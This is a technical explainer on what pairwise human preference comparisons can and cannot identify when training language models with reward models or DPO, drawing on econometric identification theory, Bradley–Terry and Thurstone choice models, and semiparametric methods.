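# What pairwise human preference data can and cannot identify about intended behaviour

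## Comparison data, trained policies and what identification means

Pairwise preference data record which of two responses a person preferred. Developers use them to train language models because a good answer is hard to define by formula, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical scores.

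The trained model's behaviour depends on its developer's decisions as well as on the comparisons. The developer has to assume how people's choices vary, pick a starting model, decide how strongly to keep the trained model close to it, and choose which pairs of responses people see. Econometricians use the term "the study of identification" for working out which conclusions follow from data and which follow from assumptions.

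### The comparison record

A comparison record holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response a human evaluator preferred. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the record as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response (the "winner") and y_l the rejected one. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or a measure of how much better the preferred response was.

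Evaluators often give more than a binary choice at first. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes collection interfaces that include an eight-point scale without ties and a five-point scale that allows a tie. Nearly all developers then reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the evaluator preferred one response.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, is well documented. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 records. This part of the training used about 33,000 prompts. Records from one ranking are not independent, and when the researchers shuffled all the records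 into a single pool, the model overfitted within one pass. Records from one ranking also cannot contradict one another, because an evaluator who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each response to each prompt. Both of the usual routes to a new policy start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives every response a reward r(x, y), a number standing for how good response y is to prompt x, and ties the choice probability to the difference between two rewards:

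P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The choice probability is the share of comparisons A would win given unlimited data. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of −3 gives 5%. The link function turns d into this probability. Here it is logistic, but any increasing curve that treats the two responses alike could replace it.

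On the older route, the developer first trains a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the labels that evaluators actually chose. Reinforcement learning follows: the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Its aim is to find the policy π that maximises

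E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is expected reward, the average score of the responses that the policy gives to the training prompts. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, the policy that preference training starts from. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For one prompt, it is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its reference probability, weighted by the new probabilities. The objective uses the average of this divergence over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the trained model often gives responses that the reference model gave rarely. If the reference model gives three responses equally often, a policy that always gives the first has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.1.

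β is the price of moving away. At β = 0.1 that policy pays 0.11 units of reward for its departure, and at β = 2 it pays 2.2. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging anything at all. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward, so that a policy and its reference model together imply a reward. Apart from a term shared by all responses to the same prompt, the implied reward is β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r and trained the policy on the comparisons directly, by minimising the average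 over all records of

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs whose order the current policy gets most wrong.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with practical gains in simpler implementation and more stable training. The method makes the same assumptions as reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, since both rely on the logistic link function, a reference model and a value of β. A developer who doubts one of these in one method has the same reason to doubt it in the other.

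### Identification and estimation

Suppose that the true probability of choosing A over B is 73%. In 100 independent comparisons, A would typically win between 64% and 82% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to between 72% and 74%. Narrowing this range is a problem of estimation. Identification concerns what an analyst could conclude if they knew the probability exactly.

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949) separated identification from statistical inference by supposing full knowledge of the probabilities behind the observations, which no finite sample provides, and asking what would still be unknown. Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo* that identification logically comes first, because if a quantity is not identified, no estimator can be expected to converge to its true value as data accumulate.

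In a simple example, a polling firm phones people at random, four in five answer, and half of those who answer support some proposal. However many calls the firm makes, it learns nothing about the views of the fifth who never answer. Support in the whole population is 40% if all of them oppose the proposal and 60% if all of them favour it, and the poll results fit every figure in that range equally well.

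These explanations are *observationally equivalent* because they imply the same distribution of data. The range from 40% to 60% is the *identified set*, which contains all the values consistent with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. Support is *partially identified* because the range is informative but contains more than one value. The firm can narrow the range to a single figure, 50%, by assuming that support is the same among people who do not answer as among people who do. Support is then *point-identified*, meaning that it has the same value in every explanation consistent with the data and the assumptions. The firm cannot use the calls to check this added assumption.

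A similar problem arises in evaluating language models. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who measures improvements with an automated judge biased towards long responses and has no unbiased human labels to compare it with. Judging more examples makes the developer's estimate more precise but brings it no closer to the actual benefit for users.

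Under these conditions, Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting from the data alone, adding assumptions in steps, and reporting how much each step shrinks the identified set. This process may yield a single value, but that is not the goal. Molinari also repeats Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. Preference training usually starts with the logistic formula already in place, so an analyst has to remove the formula to find out what it contributed.

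### Why economists met the problem first

Economists usually work with records of choices that they did not arrange. A transport economist can see who took the bus but not how much each passenger valued it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this with the position of reinforcement learning researchers, who traditionally had a simulator, took the reward as given and could generate as many trials as their computers allowed. Identification seldom limited them. Preference training changed this, because they now had to infer the reward from other people's choices.

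The classic early example of an identification problem is estimating a demand curve from market data. Each week's price and quantity mark the point where the supply and demand curves cross, and both curves shift from week to week. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true curves and blends them into a false demand curve. If the blend still slopes downwards, it fits every observation, and an economist can't detect it with more price and quantity data unless they assume more about the shifts. They can detect it with rainfall data, provided that rain affects supply but not demand. In another of Koopmans's cases, the data determine the relative influence of this year's and last year's income on demand, but not the effect of price. So a model can contain both identified and unidentified quantities, and an analyst has to check each one separately.

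Random utility models carried the problem over to individual choices. In these models, each option has a utility that varies partly by person or occasion, and the person chooses the option with the highest utility. The analyst sees only the choice. If the varying parts are independent and follow a Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of choosing one of two options takes the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model. The width of this variation is called the noise scale. If the fixed parts of the utilities stay the same, a larger noise scale brings the choice probabilities closer to 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula has no symbol for the noise scale, so it implicitly treats it as fixed in advance.

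The varying part can also be interpreted in two ways. According to the Nobel Prize website (2018), psychologists regarded individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic, whereas the economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as determined by factors that the analyst does not observe. A choice probability of 73% could come from one evaluator who picks an option 73% of the time, or from a group in which 73% of evaluators always pick it.

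Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace these models back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In 1927 he modelled each comparison as a choice between two fluctuating impressions, and the usual version of his model gives the fluctuations a normal distribution. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In 1974 McFadden connected this work to economic theory with a model of choice among any finite number of options, which he applied to urban travel. Recalling this work in Access Magazine, he credited Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. Hamilton and colleagues add that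 the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models usually look very similar once fitted, so either should serve for predicting choices, but comparisons will rarely show which of the two generated the data.

### A running example

Take an invented prompt in which a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Response A gives a number of days and explains why. Response B gives the number alone. Response C gives no number and refers the user to official food-safety advice. Evaluators have compared each pair so many times that sampling error is negligible, with these results:

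| Comparison | First response chosen | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| B against C | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| A against C | 88% | 7.3 to 1 |

The odds of A over C are the product of the other two odds, since 2.7 × 2.7 is about 7.3. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this multiplication rule in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues show that requiring it of every chain of comparisons leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The example therefore fits that model as well as any data could, so a poor fit can't explain whatever remains undetermined.

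The 73% is the probability that an evaluator chooses A, not the rate at which evaluators agree. Two evaluators who each choose A independently with probability 0.73 agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Ouyang and colleagues found that their evaluators agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, that would imply that each evaluator chose the more popular response with a probability of about 84%.

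This list gives six things an analyst might want from the three percentages, in rough order of ambition, and what each requires beyond the comparisons.

| Target | In the example | What the analyst has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities | 73%, 73% and 88% | Nothing, for pairs that evaluators have compared |
| Order | A above B above C | A reason to read a majority choice as a sign of the better response |
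| Reward differences | Whether A's lead over B equals B's lead over C | A link function and a noise scale |
| Average utility | How much evaluators as a group gain from A rather than B | An account of how evaluators differ, and a common scale for their utilities |
| Policy | How often the trained model gives A, B and C | A reference model and a value of β, on top of the reward differences |
| Intended behaviour | Whether the model ought to explain, answer briefly or refer the user elsewhere | Evidence that the labels follow what the developer or user wants |

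A row does not always depend on every row above it. For example, DPO produces a policy without estimating average utility. Rawat takes the conservative view that comparisons identify reward differences only for the pairs that the data cover, and only after the analyst has fixed conventions such as a zero point.

The last row differs from the others because no choice of formula can supply the missing information. The InstructGPT evaluators had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator reading only the prompt could misjudge what its writer wanted. In the rice example, evaluators might choose A because it explains the answer or because it is longer, and the percentages would be the same in either case.

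Someone with a comparison dataset can work through the following questions in order. The order matters because an assumption left unexamined early on affects every later answer.

1. Which pairs did evaluators compare, and what choice probabilities would unlimited data give for them?
2. Which link function and noise scale turn those probabilities into reward differences, and what supports that choice?
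3. Does the conclusion need the strength of preference, or only the order of the responses?
4. Which reference model and which β turn the rewards into a policy?
5. Would the policy change if evaluators had seen some pairs more often and others less?
6. When evaluators disagree, are they wavering or do they want different things? If they want different things, whose preferences should a single policy follow?
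7. Do the labels express the behaviour that the developer intends?
8. Where the answers leave a range instead of a single value, would the decision differ from one end of the range to the other?

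## Recovering reward differences under an assumed choice model

Comparison data leave parts of the reward undetermined even when they are most informative, which is when every evaluator judges by the same reward function, the analyst knows the link function, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

### From choice probabilities to reward differences

The logistic link function always rises, so no two reward differences give the same choice probability. An analyst can therefore run the calculation backwards:

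d = log[P / (1 − P)]

The quantity in brackets is the odds of choosing the first response, and log is the natural logarithm. In the rice example, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so each of those reward differences is about 1. The odds for A over C are 7.3 to 1, so that difference is about 2.

Since the odds multiply along a chain, the reward differences add up, so A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If evaluators had chosen A over C only 80% of the time, that pair would have given a difference of 1.4, and no set of rewards could have reproduced all three percentages. A closed loop of comparisons therefore lets the analyst test the choice model. Without the comparison of A with C, the analyst couldn't test it, because some set of rewards fits any two percentages for the other pairs.

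The differences do not determine the rewards themselves. A, B and C could have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, or of 102, 101 and 100. An analyst can add any number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x without changing any choice probability, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. c(x) can differ between prompts, since evaluators compare only responses to the same prompt.

Rawat works through a small example where the prompt is an engine's mileage and the two responses are to keep the engine or replace it. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. At high mileage, they are 0.2 and −0.5. Rawat computes the best policy for β = 0.5 and recovers the rewards from it with the DPO formula, which gives 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is correct in both cases (1.5 and 0.7). But the recovered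 reward for keeping the engine is higher at high mileage than at low mileage, while the true reward is lower. The difference between the recovered and true rewards at each mileage depends on the reference model and β, so a different reference model would have given different reward levels for the same preferences.

### Location and scale

Adding the same amount to the utility of every option changes no choice, so choice data cannot identify the absolute level of utility. SAS's manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* calls this change a location shift. Econometricians set the level by convention, usually by fixing one option's baseline at zero and measuring the others from it. With three options, they then estimate two intercepts. Stata's manual uses this convention for McFadden's choice model, which goes back to *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

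The scale needs a convention too. The course text *Static Discrete Choice Models* notes that multiplying utilities by a positive number also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This requires multiplying the random part of utility as well as the fixed part. With a noise scale s in the logistic formula, the choice probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)). A difference of 1 with s = 1 and a difference of 10 with s = 10 both give 73%, so the comparisons determine only the ratio d/s.

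The Bradley–Terry formula sets the noise scale s to 1 for every prompt, so evaluators choose a response with a one-unit lead in reward 73% of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) mostly leaves the noise scale out of its formulas because rescaling the reward has the same effect. Knox and colleagues note that the scale becomes useful when the training loss contains other terms that depend on the size of the reward. The size of the rewards also matters when a developer weighs them against the β penalty, since doubling every reward changes the policy exactly as halving β would.

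The unknown constant c(x) doesn't affect comparisons between policies on the same prompts. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so adding c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x adds c(x) to every policy's expected reward on that prompt. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a policy that always gives A has an expected reward of 2, and a policy that gives B and C equally often has an expected reward of 0.5. Adding 100 to every reward changes these to 102 and 100.5, so the difference is still 1.5.

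Comparisons between scores from different prompts depend on c(x), and the evaluators' choices contain no information about c(x). This term therefore affects the outcome when a developer keeps only the responses that score above 3, or searches for the prompts on which a model scores worst.

### Which responses the comparisons connect

An analyst can draw each response as a point and join two points with a line if evaluators compared them. A connected component is a set of points linked by paths, with no line leading out of the set. Within a component, the analyst can find the reward difference between any two responses by adding up the differences along a path between them, even if no evaluator compared the two directly. In the rice example, comparisons of A with B and B with C would have been enough to calculate A's lead over C. No path connects responses in different components, so the data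 put no limit on the difference between them.

Suppose a second team collects two more responses to the rice prompt. D recommends freezing the rice, and E asks how the user stored it. Evaluators choose D over E 82% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.5. Nobody compares D or E with A, B or C. Each column of rewards below reproduces every observed percentage.

| Response | D and E at the bottom | D and E in the middle | D and E at the top |
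|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| E | −3 | 0.2 | 3 |

From left to right, A would beat D 97%, 57% or 8% of the time. More comparisons of the same pairs would not narrow this range, but comparing one new pair across the two groups would determine the rate. If evaluators split evenly between B and D, D has the same reward as B, 1, and E has −0.5. This also fixes every other difference between the groups, such as A's lead of 2.5 over E. In general, n responses in k components give n − k independent differences, and k − 1 new pairs are enough to join all the components if each pair links two that were still separate.

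Responses to different prompts are always in different components, so each prompt has its own constant. A reward model still scores every response because developers fit a single network to all the prompts. The network may score A above D because explanations tend to win on other prompts. That ranking may well be correct, but it depends on preferences carrying over from one prompt to another, which the rice comparisons cannot confirm.

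### When one response always wins

Under a logistic link, a weak response always has some chance of winning a comparison, but in a real sample it may never win. Suppose A beats B in all 10 comparisons. The usual fitting method is to find the reward difference d that makes this result most probable. The probability of ten straight wins is 62% at d = 3, 94% at d = 5, and 99.95% at d = 10. It keeps rising as d increases, so no finite value of d is best.

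In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. published the general condition for a finite best-fitting set of rewards to exist and be unique apart from the constant. However the responses are split into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. The analyst can check this on the graph by drawing an arrow from winner to loser for each recorded win. The condition holds if every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

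The condition can hold even when a pair is unanimous. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and each pair is compared equally often, then a finite best fit exists. It gives all three the same reward, so it describes none of the pairs well.

When the condition fails, the reported difference depends on the adjustment the analyst uses to get a finite estimate. Adding half a win to each side turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and gives a difference of 3.0. Adding a tenth of a win instead gives 4.6. The ten comparisons alone support only a lower limit. With 95% confidence, A's choice probability is at least 74%, so the difference is at least 1.05.

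Ford's condition normally fails in preference training. If a dataset holds one comparison per prompt, the condition fails on every prompt because the preferred response has one win and no losses. It also fails when a prompt has a single ranking, like those the InstructGPT evaluators produced, because the top response has beaten all the others. Developers can still get finite rewards because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and labels on different prompts can push those parameters in opposite directions. Stopping training early or penalising large rewards also keeps the values finite. The sizes of the reward differences therefore depend on these design choices as well as on the labels.

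### Behaviour in several steps

A model may act in several steps, for example by searching the web before it answers. Each step can then have its own reward, while evaluators compare whole sequences of steps, or trajectories. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about such a reward. They assumed that evaluators choose between trajectories according to the logistic formula, applied to each trajectory's return. The return is the sum of the trajectory's rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t (counting from t = 0). The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

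Inverting the link gives each trajectory's return up to a constant, but not how the return divides among the steps. Suppose a two-step task has γ = 0.9, and searching earns 0 and answering earns 10. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If searching earned 9 and answering earned 0, the return would still be 9, and evaluators would make the same choices.

The general form of this change is called potential shaping. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s, with zero for states in which the task is over, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the search example, Φ is 10 after the search and 0 before it. Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, so the return changes only by the value of Φ at the starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at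 every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the reward for steps that no trajectory can reach. If evaluators only compare trajectories that start from the same prompt, Φ can also differ between starting states.

The preference data still determine the best policy, because potential shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). A developer who only wants the best policy for the same environment therefore does not need the step-by-step reward. Finding which step of a trajectory went wrong does require that reward, and the developer cannot rely on the learned reward in a new environment where previously unreachable steps become possible.

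Comparing fragments of trajectories can remove even this ambiguity. If evaluators compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparisons with it fix the absolute level of reward.

These results rely on evaluators making errors exactly as the logistic formula predicts. Knox and colleagues give an example in which evaluators make no errors. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Error-free evaluators rank the three outcomes in the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble has the higher expected reward only if the prize is 11. With logistic errors, evaluators would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000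 if it is 11. Unlimited comparisons would distinguish the two prizes, but a few hundred would not.

### When the number of steps varies

The constant matters when a policy can affect how many steps a task takes. Knox and colleagues consider comparisons between segments with equal numbers of steps and no discounting. Adding c to the reward for each step raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so the choice probabilities do not change. In their example, an agent moves across a grid and loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Equal-length comparisons would fit a reward of +1 per step equally well, but under that reward the best policy is never to reach the goal.

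The problem also appeared in practice. In grid tasks that ended at a goal, the standard model produced catastrophically poor results with both real and simulated evaluators, unless the researchers added a stopgap correction. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to a fixed length. They also propose a different choice model, in which evaluators judge how good the decisions were instead of adding up rewards.

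The positive result from Skalse and colleagues still holds, because their evaluators compare complete trajectories, which can differ in length. Under the original reward, a three-step route has a total reward of −3 and a ten-step route −10. Under the altered reward, the totals are 3 and 10. Evaluators would favour the shorter route in the first case and the longer one in the second, so comparing such routes distinguishes the two rewards.

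When a language model gives one answer and the developer scores it as a whole, there is only one step, so the problem does not arise. It can arise if the developer trains a reward model on comparisons of single turns, adds up its scores over a conversation, and lets the language model influence when the conversation ends. An arbitrary constant in the scores then encourages long or short conversations. Single-step comparisons also contain no information about γ, as Knox and colleagues point out, so the developer has to decide how much later turns should count.

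### From finitely many comparisons to a general preference

Evaluators can compare only a tiny share of all possible responses, so the analyst has to infer their preferences over the rest. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study when these inferences converge to a single ordering as comparisons accumulate. They seek to recover only the order of the alternatives and assume no link function.

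*Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives a simple example of failure. A person chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. An experimenter offers pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, some continuous preference fits them all yet ranks 0 above 1. It can follow the usual order everywhere except in a narrow band near 0 that the experimenter has not yet tested. If the experimenter knew the choices for all pairs of these fractions, continuity would rule out such a preference.

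Chambers and colleagues show that the estimates converge on a single preference under the following conditions, along with a technical one on the set of alternatives:

- Preferences are "locally strict", so that close to any pair in which one alternative is at least as good as the other, there is a pair in which it is strictly better. This excludes broad regions of indifference.
- The set of preferences under consideration is closed, which means that a sequence of preferences in the set cannot converge to one outside it. The example with the narrow band breaks this condition.
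- The compared alternatives eventually come close to every possible alternative, and the person compares every pair of them.

A version for error-prone choices replaces the last condition with random sampling of pairs from the whole set, with no chance of drawing a tie. It then picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. All the analyst needs to know about the error rates is that people choose the better alternative more often than not. The method never needs a repeated comparison, which is encouraging for datasets with one label per pair. Applying it to text is harder, because the analyst would have to say which responses count as close to each other and defend the claim that preferences change gradually between them.

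Recovering utilities takes more than recovering the preference order. *Recovering utility* (2023) shows that utilities can converge to the wrong limit even when the estimated preference is correct at every stage. Its construction can be applied to the rice example. Rewards of 0.587, 0.577 and 0.567 put A, B and C in the right order, and their squares sum to about 1, a common normalisation. An analyst can keep shrinking the gaps while preserving the order and the normalisation. In the limit all three rewards are equal, which would mean that evaluators do not care which response they get.

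Chambers and colleagues rule this out for choices between monetary lotteries by fixing the utility of the lowest payoff at 0 and the highest at 1, and by assuming that people prefer more money to less. Responses to a prompt have no comparable measure that everyone accepts. The amount of data needed can also be very large. One of their guarantees for error-prone choices covers utilities that do not change too steeply. Under that guarantee, if each alternative is described by ten numbers, halving the maximum error takes about a million times as many comparisons.

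### Checks to run on a dataset

An analyst can find out how far a dataset is from the favourable case before fitting any model.

1. **Count the components.** For each prompt, merge identical responses, join the pairs that evaluators compared, and count the connected components. Treat any reward difference between components as a product of the model's generalisation. If a decision depends on such a difference, collect a comparison that bridges the gap.

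2. **Look for unanimous labels.** List the pairs in which one response won every time, then draw the arrows from winners to losers and check Ford's condition within each component. Where it fails, report a lower limit for the difference and state which penalty or stopping rule produced the fitted value. Refitting with a weaker penalty shows how much of the value came from the penalty.

3. **Count the comparisons per pair.** With a single label, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, and the analyst cannot estimate that pair's choice probability without borrowing from other pairs. With n independent labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(nP(1 − P)). To pin down A's lead over B to within 0.1 in either direction, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,000 labels. The same precision takes about 3,650 labels for a pair that splits 88 to 12, and about 39,000 for one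 that splits 99 to 1.

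## Separating the order of responses from the strength of preference

Converting a choice probability of 73% into a reward difference of 1 relies on the logistic formula, and the comparisons provide little reason to prefer that formula to similar ones. Without it, an analyst can still tell which response in each pair most evaluators prefer, but needs other assumptions to work out how strongly they prefer it.

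### Two links that fit the same choices

The usual version of Thurstone's model has a normal link, so the choice probability is Φ(d), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. Under this link, 73% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.616. In the rice example, A's lead over C is then twice that, or 1.232, and the model predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, compared with 88% under the logistic link. Even an analyst who knew the two 73% figures exactly would need nearly 4,000 comparisons of A with C to shrink the 95% margin of error to the gap between these predictions.

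The two links differ more for lopsided pairs. If one unit is the lead that wins 73% of the time, a response that wins 99.9% of the time leads by 6.9 units under the logistic link and 5.0 under the normal link. If β is also one unit and the reference model gives the two responses equally often, the best policy gives the weaker response about once in 1,000 answers under the logistic link and about once in 150 under the normal link.

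Both links put A above B and B above C, as does any increasing link that gives 50% at a difference of zero. If the same link applies to every pair, A's lead over B also equals B's lead over C, because both pairs split 73 to 27.

The second conclusion depends on a coincidence in the numbers. Suppose instead that B beats C 82% of the time and A beats C 92% of the time. B's lead over C is now larger than A's lead over B, but the three percentages put no upper limit on how much larger. It could be 1.2 times as large or 50 times as large, because some increasing curve fits all three percentages in either case. The logistic formula makes it 1.5 times as large.

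### What economists recover without a known link

Econometricians have studied choice models with unknown link functions since the 1970s. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) reviews this work and applies it to language models.

Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score method makes the weakest assumption about noise. It requires only that the noise in each comparison have a median of zero, so that the better response wins more often than not. The size and shape of the noise can vary from one comparison to the next. The method selects rewards whose order agrees with as many labels as possible.

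Because the method uses only the sign of each reward difference, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the rice example as well as rewards of 2, 1.99 and 0. Economists identify more than the order by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of measured characteristics. Suppose a response's reward is a times its accuracy plus b times its brevity. If evaluators split evenly between a response that is one point more accurate and another that is two points briefer, then a = 2b. With enough variation in the characteristics, such ties determine all the weights up to a common scale. Kallus doubts that the method can identify much beyond such linear rewards, because a flexible reward function can change shape in many ways without changing the sign of any difference.

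Maximum score also needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for many other methods.

Stephen Cosslett (in 1983) and Roger Klein and Richard Spady (in 1993) assumed more about the noise, namely that it has the same distribution in every comparison. One unknown link then turns all utility differences into choice probabilities. Econometricians call this a single-index model because everything about a pair affects the choice through a single number, the index. The percentages now give information about strength of preference, because a pair that splits 88 to 12 must have a larger utility gap than a pair that splits 73 to 27.

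Cosslett's method takes each candidate set of weights, finds the increasing curve that best fits the choices, and keeps the candidate with the best fit. Klein and Spady estimate the curve by regressing choices on the index. Their estimates of the weights are as precise as possible when the curve is not known in advance. Both methods recover a fixed number of weights up to scale, under conditions that rule out other weights with the same fit.

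These conditions can be hard to apply to text. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, review a related problem in which people differ in the weight they give each characteristic. Earlier results required a characteristic that could take arbitrarily extreme values, unless the analyst assumed a form for the noise. A price can come close to this in a study of shopping, but responses to a prompt have no obvious equivalent.

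### Learning a policy without the link

Kallus avoids estimating weights by making the policy itself the target. The developer sets a divergence budget κ, which is one way to set β, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average divergence from the reference model is at most κ. With KL divergence, the best policy π* implies the true reward r* in the same way as in DPO:

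r*(x, y) = β* h*(x, y) + λ(x), where h*(x, y) = log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here β* is the penalty weight at which the policy exactly uses up the budget, and λ(x) is the term shared by all responses to the prompt. Now suppose that evaluators choose A over B with probability F(r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)), where F is an unknown increasing function. Substituting for r* cancels λ(x) and leaves

P(A preferred to B, given x) = F(β*[h*(x, A) − h*(x, B)]) = G(h*(x, A) − h*(x, B)), where G(u) = F(β*u)

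The analyst knows neither F nor β*, so they can be combined into one unknown function G without loss. If the best policy is realisable, meaning the developer's training can reach it, the comparisons follow a single-index model whose index comes from a policy in the family the developer can train. The developer can then search over policies directly, without fitting a reward model or choosing a link. Multiplying every value of h by the same positive number does not change the final policy, because the developer rescales the policy afterwards to meet the budget.

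A wrong policy might still fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose the true index is m(u) whenever the wrong policy's index is u, for some increasing function m. An unknown link can undo m, so the percentages alone can't rule the wrong policy out. With three responses, however, the gaps must add up under both policies:

m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all gaps in an interval around zero, the only increasing solutions have the form m(u) = a·u. The two policies then differ only in scale, and the budget fixes the scale. With two responses per prompt, there is no sum to check, so m could be almost any increasing function that treats the two responses alike.

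Chains of comparisons work like a ruler. Suppose that on some prompts each response in a chain beats the next 62% of the time. If the first response beats the third 73% of the time and the fourth 82% of the time, then a 73% lead is twice a 62% lead, and an 82% lead is three times a 62% lead. An 82% lead is therefore 1.5 times a 73% lead, which settles the altered rice example without the logistic formula.

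Kallus's result requires the following:

- The choice probability depends only on the reward difference, through one increasing function shared by all comparisons.
- The budget is tight enough that a policy that simply maximised reward would exceed it.
- The best policy is realisable.
- The implied rewards are bounded, and the data cover every pair of responses that the reference model could produce. Drawing both responses independently from the reference model ensures this coverage.
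- For every gap u within the index's range and every small gap v, some prompt has three responses separated by those gaps, and evaluators could be shown all three pairs.

The last condition is about the pairs that evaluators could see with unlimited data. A real dataset with one pair per prompt contains no such triples, so the analyst has to treat similar prompts as substitutes for one another. If the best policy is not realisable, the choice probabilities still follow a single-index model, but different fitting methods may produce different policies.

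Kallus adapts three fitting methods from econometrics. One of them, the profiled method, follows Cosslett. It finds the best increasing link function for each candidate policy, then keeps the policy with the best fit. Kallus proves that this method converges to the right policy but gives no convergence rate, and the loss can be rough enough to make training difficult.

The orthogonalised method follows Klein and Spady. It estimates the link by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar index values, then adjusts the policy to fit the labels under that estimate. Small errors in the estimated link have little effect on the policy. The method can't distinguish an index from its negative, and a policy with the wrong sign would seek low rewards. The developer therefore has to check afterwards that wins are more frequent at higher index values.

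The ranking method finds an index that is higher in comparisons the first response won than in those it lost, without estimating the link. Kallus uses a smooth version that resembles DPO. If s_i is the policy's log-ratio for the preferred response in record i minus its log-ratio for the rejected one, DPO with β = 1 minimises the average of −log σ(s_i), while the smooth ranking method minimises the average of −log σ(s_i + s_j) over pairs of records.

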